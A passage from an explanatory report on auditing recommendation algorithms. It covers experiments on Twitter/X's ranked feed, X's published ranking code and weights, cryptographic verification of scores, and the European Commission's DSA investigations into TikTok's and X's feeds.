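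The gap in the last row does support some conclusions. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. What users said about political tweets in February 2023 conflicts with the explanation a company might give, that people stay longer because they are getting what they want. The accounts people follow can't fully explain the anger and hostility either, because the chronological timeline came from those same accounts. The researchers also re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This simulated timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

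It was also more one-sided. Almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this imbalance. Both versions had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so they are a rough guide to what a platform could do with all the tweets available to it.

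These findings do not reveal how Twitter's ranking weighted different kinds of engagement. Milli and colleagues report that by April 2023 the ranking used predictions of ten kinds, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. The study measured 26 outcomes, but these included none of the predictions, and it could not include tweets that ranked too low to be shown. Many different sets of weights therefore fit its results.

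The gap is also consistent with Twitter having given stated preferences some weight. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. People answer surveys far less often than they click, so these predictions are harder to get right. A platform could therefore give predicted survey answers a large weight and still show people tweets they say they don't want. Economics also has a long tradition of trusting people's choices over their answers, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think he or she hopes to hear.

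Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the gap in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. The accounts people followed tended to express the users' own values (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the ranking amplified were slightly negatively correlated with users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). People's likes and reposts were in line with their stated values, but their replies matched those values far less, and Democrats' replies on average went against them. If X gives replies a lot of weight, it would show users more posts like the ones they argue with.

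This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 149 participants supplied usable likes, reposts and replies, 961 in all, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally. The feeds they collected could not show how heavily replies count, so they relied on material that Twitter published in 2023, which gives a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like.

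### Rearranging the feed

An extension can also change a feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. The extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it had at least four of them.

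The 1,256 people who finished were all Democrats or Republicans. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed for half the group. In the other, with 529, it inserted more polarising posts. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then rearranged feeds for a week. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 before and after.

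Warmth rose by 2.11 degrees compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) when people saw fewer polarising posts, and fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79) when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the recent growth in hostility between US parties, but both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Warmth ratings given inside the feed moved in the same direction. Anger and sadness fell when people saw fewer polarising posts and rose when they saw more, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

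The experiment measured how the researchers' own ranking affected users, so it does not prove that X polarises people, still less that X aims to do so. Its closest evidence about X's own behaviour comes from the first three days, when polarising posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw. The researchers think that a ranking built on engagement probably amplifies such posts already, because political posts attracted more engagement than others. But polarising posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, so the data give no sign that such a ranking rewards hostility in particular.

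The leaked memo recorded that a change to reduce false content could not go ahead at Facebook if it reduced engagement too much. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss in visits, likes or reposts when they demoted polarising posts. But the treated group's repost rate was 0.46 per cent, more than a third below the control group's 0.74 per cent. That difference could be chance in a sample of this size, though a company that tested the change on millions of users would know whether it was real. The study therefore doesn't settle whether X would lose engagement by demoting such posts.

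### Switching X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how X's own ranking affects people. They paid US users, recruited by the polling company YouGov, to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters of them had used the ranked feed before, so the experiment tested both switching it on and switching it off.

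Switching the ranking on changed some political attitudes. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all such questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

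Some participants also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds. The table compares the posts. The categories overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

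Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The tilt is conservative because conservative posts increased more, by about a fifth, the researchers estimate, compared with 3 per cent for liberal posts.

This study measured both what the ranking selected and how it affected users, and it links the two through the accounts people follow. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed, and so continued to see much of the same material. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as a reason why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the ranking off, found no political effect. They concede that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in unobserved ways, but the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off remained after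 they adjusted for age, education and similar traits.

This evidence does not establish what the ranking was optimised for. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, as one would expect if the ranking were optimised for engagement. But posts also collect likes because the ranking shows them to many people, so the higher average is partly a result of the ranking itself. The conservative tilt could have come from an instruction to favour conservative posts, or from an ordinary engagement score at a time when conservative activists were good at provoking replies. Huszár and colleagues had found a similar tilt under Twitter's previous owners, which makes the engagement explanation more credible but does not rule out an instruction.

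### Who took part, and when

All these studies depend on volunteers except Twitter's own experiment, which assigned accounts without recruiting anyone. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 5,626 people began the screening and 1,256 (22 per cent) finished. Many dropped out because they used a phone or an unsupported browser. The researchers also turned away people whose feeds were less than 5 per cent political, so the experiment provides little evidence about users who come for sport. They say they chose this group deliberately, so that the feeds would contain political posts for the change to affect, and that the effect did not differ by party.

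Of Milli and colleagues' participants, 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of Twitter users in a large national survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent. The main political findings held when the researchers analysed left- and right-leaning users separately. They also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case participants' own politics had biased their judgements, and got broadly the same results. These checks reasonably support the direction of the findings, but the size of the effects could well differ across all users.

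Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X can change its ranking at any time, even in the middle of a study. The most recent feeds in the audits described here date from autumn 2024. Other platforms have the same problem. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of that platform and reported poor reproducibility. A regulator can still use a past measurement to check whether something the company said about its feed was true at the time, even though the measurement cannot show how X ranks posts today.

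### The problem of choosing a baseline

A chronological feed is also a ranking, one that favours accounts that post often, although it can seem neutral because nobody has to choose any weights. If a user follows a newspaper that posts 40 times a day and ten friends who each post once a day, the newspaper fills four-fifths of the chronological feed. A ranked feed that gave the newspaper half the space would appear to demote news, although the newspaper would still take up ten times as much room as any one friend. This may explain some of the drop in news posts that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

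The algorithm also shapes the chronological feed used as a baseline, because people follow accounts that they discover in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and Gauthier and colleagues measured it. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had not. An auditor who assumed that the algorithm had not affected those chronological feeds would have missed part of the ranking's influence.

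Twitter's control group had a related flaw. Its members still saw what their friends with ranked feeds retweeted, and still received personalised search results, notifications and account suggestions. Huszár and colleagues argue that this spillover should make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. The same reasoning applies to the accounts people follow, but not to the advantage of frequent posters, which could bias a result in either direction.

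Researchers have tried other baselines. Milli and colleagues used stated preferences, which introduced users' bias towards their own side. Epstein and colleagues checked which of all the recent posts from followed accounts reached the ranked feed, a method that leaves out posts X recommends from accounts the user doesn't follow. Stated preferences are the better comparison for checking a claim that a feed gives people what they want, while the chronological feed is the right one for learning what changes when someone switches feeds in the app. To isolate the effect of a single ranking weight, which neither comparison does, an auditor would have to compare X's ranking with a copy in which only that weight was different, for similar users on the same days. X could run such a test on its own servers, but an outsider with a browser extension can only rearrange posts that X has already selected.

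## The ranking code that X has published

Nobody can isolate a single ranking weight by comparing feeds from the outside, but someone who can read the ranking code may find it there. X is the only major social network that has published elements of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). No law required X to publish them, so it also chose what to leave out, and its choices have changed between releases.

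### The releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter (now X) published the first version on GitHub on 31 March 2023, without the trained models. Elon Musk wrote that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", but a programmer who had searched the code told Fortune that without the models the release was "all hat and no cattle" (Robison, 2023). A reader could see that Twitter predicted how likely each user was to reply to a post, but could not reproduce the prediction.

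Musk also said that the company would change the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the public code repository since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added about 65,000 lines in a single step. Much of the interest in it concerned code that let Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, label posts as spam, violent or low quality.

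On 20 January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. Its core is Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from Grok. PPC Land (2026) found that the repository contained no ranking weights, trained model, training data or code for choosing ads. Musk had promised the ad code ten days before the release. Engadget reports that X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons". heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* linked the release to pressure from European regulators, who had fined X €120 million the month before.

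Musk had promised a new version every four weeks. When X updated the repository on 15 May, its history held two entries, but his schedule implied about five. X may have merged several changes into one. According to the notes in xAI's *x algorithm*, the update added code that places ads in the feed and a model that outsiders could run. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), a web page partly written by chatbots, describes the model as a 3-gigabyte "toy" with two layers and 256 dimensions, and says that X withheld the parameters it uses in production. The page wrongly describes the update as the repository's first publication, so it isn't very reliable. If its description of the model is right, people can see how the calculation runs, but the model's predictions may not resemble those behind real feeds.

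X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. It also published the filters that remove posts, but it still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company wants to stop spammers from using these systems to evade the rules.

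In January, X had also cited security as its reason for hiding the weights, but it published them within seven months. If a platform refuses to give an auditor a ranking weight on security grounds, the auditor can point to that reversal. The case for hiding a spam detector is stronger, because a spammer with a copy could adjust a message until it passed.

### X's case and the researchers' reply

X presents the releases as a way for the public to check and improve its work. Musk said in January that people could watch the company struggle with a "dumb" algorithm in real time. In August Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that its engineers would consider code submitted by outsiders. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, he also said that people outside the company can run some of the systems themselves, including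 the ranker. Alongside the code, X began piloting Under the Hood, a page where selected users can see whether X has labelled their account or posts in ways that may limit their reach.

Researchers had sharply criticised the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and told Engadget that it gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ranking methods, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

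The August release resolves the complaint about weights. If Coleman is right that outsiders can run the ranker, it also partly resolves Lazzaroni's complaint, but to recreate a real feed they would need the trained parameters that X uses and the user's history. Kumari's account of what X published does not mention training data, so Foroughifar's objection still applies.

### What a reply was worth in 2023

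In the 2023 code, every weight had a placeholder value of 0.0. The real values were in a README (an explanatory text file) in a companion repository. The values listed here come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, except for the last row, which comes from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
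| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 |

On these figures, a reply counted for 13.5 ÷ 0.5 = 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. But Engadget says a reply was worth 27 retweets. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, also took that figure from the README, according to Solomon Messing's April 2023 post for CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics.

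The accounts differ because Twitter changed the file. Landian News reports that the company replaced the original weights with new ones, and the Knight First Amendment Institute also noted an update after the release. In the version Messing described, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The revision halved the reply weight, so "27 retweets" is correct for the original README and "27 likes" for the revised one. Anyone who uses these figures to explain an experiment on X users has to check which version applied at the time, and still has to trust that the README matched the live system.

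### One post's path through the August 2026 code

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* is the clearest account of how posts currently reach the feed. It is a secondary source, a blog post whose writer traced the August code with the help of AI, but Antipov also reports that copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like.

When a user opens the feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds other posts by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picking posts whose numbers fit the user's. Filters remove duplicates and posts the user has already seen. Phoenix then makes about 60 predictions for each remaining post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it.

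The table shows the weighted sum calculation for an invented post from an account the user does not follow, using four of the 60 predictions.

| Action | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.03 | 5 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 0.002 | 20 | 0.040 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −234 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.187 |

In this example, a one in 10,000 chance of a report lowers the score by slightly more than a 4 per cent chance of a like raises it. The formula uses predictions and contains no count of reports, so people on X misread it when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Actual reports could still affect the model's later training, or other systems outside the formula.

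The code then adjusts the total. If another post by the same author already ranks higher, the code multiplies this post's score by 0.625, which brings it to 0.117. Because the user does not follow the author, the code multiplies the score again by 0.75, for a final score of 0.087. The same 0.75 applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If few people have seen a post and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, the code may instead raise it to about fifteenth place, to give new accounts some chance of an audience. Another step spreads similar posts apart.

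X applies visibility rules to the 50 best candidates, and 35 appear in the feed. The rules include 26 checks that X skips when the user follows the author, so X can hide a post from non-followers while still showing it to followers. Lastly, the system that places ads can move ordinary posts so that ads appear next to suitable ones.

The weight of a reply has fallen from 27 times that of a like in the revised 2023 README to 10 times. However, X adds 15 to the reply weight when the user and the author of an original post follow each other, making it 20, or 40 times the weight of a like. So X now rewards predicted conversation between people who follow each other more than predicted conversation with others. No study of feeds had been able to establish this. It is harder to tell how large the shift is in practice, because the two sets of weights apply to predictions from different models and,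 according to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

### From written rules to learned parameters

Some ranking criteria can no longer be read in X's code, even though X has published more of it. In March 2023, for example, the code boosted paying subscribers, who get a blue checkmark, by multiplying their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Any programmer could find that rule and object to it. Bekavac and Mayer found that the rule was gone by 2025, but the code still passed an author's subscriber status to the ranking model as one of its inputs. Subscriber status might raise a post's ranking, lower it or have no effect, depending on the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), which X had not released.

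X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the January 2026 version. A transformer that learns from users' histories may still favour subscribers without an input labelled "subscriber". If subscribers' posts attract more replies than other people's, a model trained to predict replies will score them higher as long as something in the data, such as the author's identity, is associated with paying. Auditors cannot identify such a preference by reading the parameters. They need the trained model so that they can run it on pairs of posts that differ only in whether the author subscribes, and compare the scores.

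*Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X now has a right-wing slant because the model has learned to prefer posts that provoke reactions, so Musk does not have to instruct his programmers to create it. The comment does not test the new model, and the published code does not make such a test possible.

The change is also smaller than some descriptions suggest. Twitter was already weighting predictions in 2023, although Lazzaroni told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares and the new one by predictions. The main difference is what the model bases its predictions on. People at X still set many values by hand, including the weights, the 0.75 multiplier and the bonus for mutual followers. The weight X gives a reply is still a number in a configuration file, while the model's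 parameters determine whose posts it expects to get replies. An auditor can start with the file to check whether the system rewards conversation, but needs the model to check whether it favours a political party.

### An audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer studied how much an outsider could establish from a code release alone. They examined the repository after its September 2025 update, when it contained about 615,000 lines of code. They did not examine the Grok-based repository of 2026, which appeared after they had begun, and X's help pages still referred to the older repository.

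There was too much code to read from beginning to end, so they worked backwards. They first used X's public statements to list features that the company described as live or new, such as Grok's labels. They then traced each feature back from the code that assembles the finished timeline to whatever produced the data it used. Each trace ended either inside the repository or where running code relied on something that X had not released.

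They checked each component's reachability, meaning whether the code that serves the feed ever calls it. Old code often stays in a repository after the system has stopped using it, so they set aside unreachable components and sorted the rest into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
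| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow: 0.75 in the code, but X can override it |
| III, interface only | That the code requests something, and the kind of answer it gets | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV, opaque | A name | An internal table of "evergreen" content |

Bekavac and Mayer traced how a subscriber's reply would be scored for a viewer who did not follow the subscriber, to show how the classes mix. They could confirm that the reply had to be less than 48 hours old, because the limit is written into the code (class I). An external model called Navi then made 15 predictions about the reply (class III), and the system combined these in a weighted sum, with weights set elsewhere (class II). By default, the code would multiply the sum by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author and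 by 0.75 again because the post was a reply, leaving 56 per cent of it. They could not tell whether X used those defaults.

They found 13 dead ends in all, which fall into four groups.

| Missing from the release | Dead ends | What an auditor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the scores for similarity of interests, and the settings behind the reputation score | 4 | How the system scores a post, and how much a subscription matters |
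| Grok's prompts, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality", and how often Grok is wrong |
| The origin of "evergreen" posts, "evergreen" videos and the non-blue checkmarks, and the code behind a video carousel | 4 | Who selects content or accounts for special treatment, and by which criteria |
| The values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches that turn components on | 2 | Which user actions the system rewards, and which components run at all |

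All 30 weights defaulted to 0.0, so anyone who took the code literally would have concluded that X gave every post the same score. The lack of actual values is the most serious gap for an audit of objectives. The August 2026 release does not fill it, because the weights in that release belong to a different system. That system ranks posts with Phoenix, which was an alternative model, switched off by default, in the 2025 code.

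The reachability check also prevented unused code from being mistaken for part of the current feed. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the release did not define. These looked like further dead ends, but all of them were in code left over from 2023 that the 2025 feed no longer reached. One belonged to a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check, an auditor could have accused X of suppressing its competitors on the basis of this unused filter.

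Even code that runs may not affect ranking. Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics. Consistent with that comment, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that uses the label. But the system can log how many posts with each label it served to a given user, and they could not rule out that unreleased software reads those logs, for example to train another model.

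The audit therefore produces mainly precise questions rather than findings about X's behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer recommend using the list of dead ends to draft requests under the EU's Digital Services Act. A researcher could ask for the values of 30 named weights on a given date, which is harder for a company to deflect than a request to explain its algorithm.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

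Everything so far assumes that X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't confirm this, and X has claimed only an approximate match. X's January documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, calls the code "representative" of the internal model apart from certain optimisations for scale. X's older repository, *the algorithm*, lacks the top-level file needed to build the whole program, according to its notes, so nobody can compile it and compare the result with what is on X's servers.

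In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to invite third parties to verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Kumari reports that X let outside specialists review the code before the August release. Such a review does not establish what the servers are running.

An inspector admitted to X's premises could check that directly. The inspector would build the program from the published code and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. The files on the servers should have the same hash. The result would apply only to the moment of the visit, so it would soon be out of date if X still changes its algorithm every day or two.

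Researchers outside the company can test the code against the feeds that users receive. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports, for instance, that the code puts account suggestions in sixth place. If they regularly appeared elsewhere in users' feeds, X would evidently be running different code or settings. A match would prove much less, because X could multiply the scores of a favoured account without moving the suggestions.

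### Proving a score without revealing the model

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check individual results without being given the model. One party uses it to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues have applied the method to Twitter's ranking model, whose structure the company published in 2023.

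First, X would commit to its model by combining the trained parameters with a random number, hashing the result and publishing the hash. Nobody could work out the parameters from the hash, and X could not later substitute other parameters, because in practice it could not find any that produce the same hash.

X would then score posts as usual. For each score under audit, it would also produce a proof that it knows parameters that match the published hash, and that the published calculation, run with those parameters on the given input, gives that score. The auditor would use a program to check the proof against the hash, the input and the score. If X had secretly doubled the score of 0.187 in the earlier example, it could not produce a proof for 0.374 that passed this check.

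A company could run the right model on a false history of what the user had liked, and the proof would still be valid. X would therefore also have to commit to its records of posts and user actions, ideally when it created them. Users could then check that the record of their own activity was correct.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to create a proof. A computer has to translate every step of the model's calculation into equations and show that they all hold, which takes far more work than running the model, although checking the proof is quick. The amount of computation would also depend on what the auditor wanted to know. One proof is enough to confirm the score of a single post, but to confirm that a feed contains the highest-ranked posts, X would have to prove that it correctly scored all of the few thousand candidates and correctly applied the later adjustments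 and filters.

Random sampling would greatly reduce the number of feeds X had to prove. X could commit to every feed as it delivered it, and the auditor could then pick a random sample for X to prove. If X had tampered with 1 per cent of feeds, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The auditor has to choose the sample after X commits, because otherwise X could behave well only in the feeds it knew the auditor would check.

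A valid proof establishes that X applied a particular model to particular data and reported the result correctly. It does not reveal what data X trained the model on, why X chose the weights or whether the model favours one party, so X could commit to a badly biased model and still produce a valid proof for every score. The proof also does not cover posts that never became candidates, unless X proves the retrieval step too.

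The method would be most useful combined with compelled access. An auditor with legal powers could study the parameters on X's premises, test them for political bias and calculate their hash. If the hash matched the one X had published, the auditor could confirm that this was the model X had committed to. The parameters would stay secret, and each later proof would link a user's feed to the model the auditor had examined. X would have to publish a new hash whenever it changed the model, so the auditor would know that the earlier findings might no longer apply.

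## The European Commission's investigations of the TikTok and X feeds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal powers needed for such an examination. It enforces the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and has been investigating X since December 2023 and TikTok since February 2024. On 6 November 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's ranking criteria give viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had taken such an action before. They also said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

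### What the Commission can demand

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms, whether or not they are under investigation, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company can do this in very general terms. TikTok published an explanation of this type before the DSA existed. Its 2020 post *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* describes finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest, and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. Readers can tell which of the two signals counts more, but not whether it counts twice as much or 200 times as much, or how either compares with pressing "not interested".

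The other provisions give the Commission more.

| Article | What the Commission can obtain | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | A public description of the main ranking parameters | 6% of annual worldwide turnover |
| 40(3) | An explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of algorithms | 6% |
| 67 | Documents, data and written answers, from the company and from others likely to hold relevant information | 1% for misleading answers, or for ignoring a binding request |
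| 68 | Statements from anyone who agrees to an interview | None for declining |
| 69 | Entry to premises, copies of records, and explanations of algorithms from staff | 1% for refusing an inspection |
| 72 | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations; an order to keep documents | 1% for not complying |

The Commission can also fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that it withholds information due under a binding request or resists an inspection.

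Article 40(3) is unusually close to an audit of objectives because it covers testing, and a full explanation of the testing should include the metric used to decide which changes to launch. But the company writes that explanation for the regulator, so internal documents, which staff wrote for one another, are better evidence. The Commission could use an Article 67 request to obtain something like the April 2020 memo on Zuckerberg's reluctance to lose "meaningful social interactions", if it knew enough to ask for records of rejected changes.

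Interviews under Article 68 are voluntary, so they can help when a former employee wants to talk, but they do little to get answers from a current employee who refuses. During an inspection, however, officials can question any member of staff about facts or documents, and they can bring outside experts.

The penalties could lead a company to hide a damaging document if it thought the Commission was unlikely to learn of it. The company would risk 1 per cent of its turnover plus any daily fines for hiding the document, while the breach that the document would prove could cost it 6 per cent.

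### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission opened the TikTok case on 19 February 2024. It covered addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system, the protection of minors, advertising transparency and researchers' access to public data. The advertising part ended in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

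A preliminary finding formally states the Commission's case, and the company can reply before any decision. The finding of 6 February 2026 concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use when it assessed its risks, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

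The Commission said its evidence consisted of TikTok's risk assessment reports, internal data and documents, and answers to multiple requests for information, along with a review of scientific research and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. It did not say what the internal data contained. The omission it criticised was only in the risk assessment. A product team could closely track how often people open the app as a measure of success while colleagues leave that figure out of the risk report. Only internal documents could show whether that happened at TikTok.

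The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system, but did not specify how the ranking should change. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

### The November finding on viewing time

By November the Commission was more specific about its concerns. TikTok's main feed, For You, treats watching and liking as signs of interest, so someone who repeatedly watches videos about weight loss is shown more of them. The Commission believes this can worsen sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem and eating disorders, and that TikTok neither assessed the risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

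The finding about ranking criteria comes from the part on measures. As Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* summarises it, pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives "greater weight" to how long people watch than to what they ask to see less of. According to Martin, officials added at a briefing that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

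The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. One official called this the "least harmful" category. The choice made the case harder to prove in one respect, because no single video was objectionable, but it kept the focus on the recommender. If the sample had included banned videos, TikTok could have blamed lapses in moderation.

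Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They described their testing equipment as among the most advanced in the world, and kept their methods secret so that platforms could not game them. One official said they "had enough information without" the exact algorithm.

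The Commission has not published how many test accounts it used or how many videos each one watched, and these numbers affect what the sample can show. Twenty accounts watching 1,000 videos each could show a feed narrowing over many hours, while 1,000 accounts watching 20 each could show only how a feed starts. The public also doesn't know how the accounts behaved, who judged the videos, or how often similar videos would have appeared without personalisation. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. The investigators could have used that feed as a baseline, but they have not said whether they did.

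TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). This denial is too broad to show whether the company disputes the role of viewing time, the harm or the failure of its safeguards. TikTok may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, but it cannot see confidential information or the Commission's internal documents. It will have a fair complaint if it cannot see enough of the method to contest the measurements. Outsiders cannot check the findings until the Commission adopts a decision, which it would have to publish with confidential material removed.

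### What "greater weight" could mean

A regulator that tests a feed from outside and says it is optimised for watching may mean only that the feed follows what users watch whenever this conflicts with the button they press, not that the ranking score includes a number for watching. Several designs would produce that behaviour.

A hypothetical feed awards one point for each second it predicts a user will spend on a video. It predicts 25 seconds for a weight-loss video and 12 for a cooking video. If pressing "not interested" deducts 10 points from all weight-loss videos, they still rank higher, by 15 to 12. If it deducts 20, they rank lower, by 5 to 12. But if the 20-point deduction halves each day, it falls to 10 on the second day, and the weight-loss videos rank higher again. In a third design, the deduction is large and permanent but applies only to videos by the same creator, so other creators'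 weight-loss videos are unaffected.

The officials said that the button stops working after a while, which fits the fading deduction. It also fits the third design, if other creators' videos take time to fill the gap. The code or internal documents would show which design TikTok uses, and the Commission may already know from the documents it obtained.

The Commission may not have to know what TikTok's feed is optimised for to make its legal case. Article 35 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have to assess, and the Commission can show that a safeguard fails without explaining why. An auditor of objectives also has to establish what TikTok's managers were trying to increase. A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement, but a ranking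 that favours viewing time does not by itself prove that engagement was the managers' goal. They might have regarded viewing time as the best available proxy for enjoyment, as YouTube's managers once did.

### TikTok's own risk report

The DSA also obliges TikTok to publish a version of its risk assessment, so outsiders can compare part of the company's reasoning with the Commission's criticism. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 report, in which TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content".

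TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, so the description would fit a limit of two similar videos in every ten or a limit of eight.

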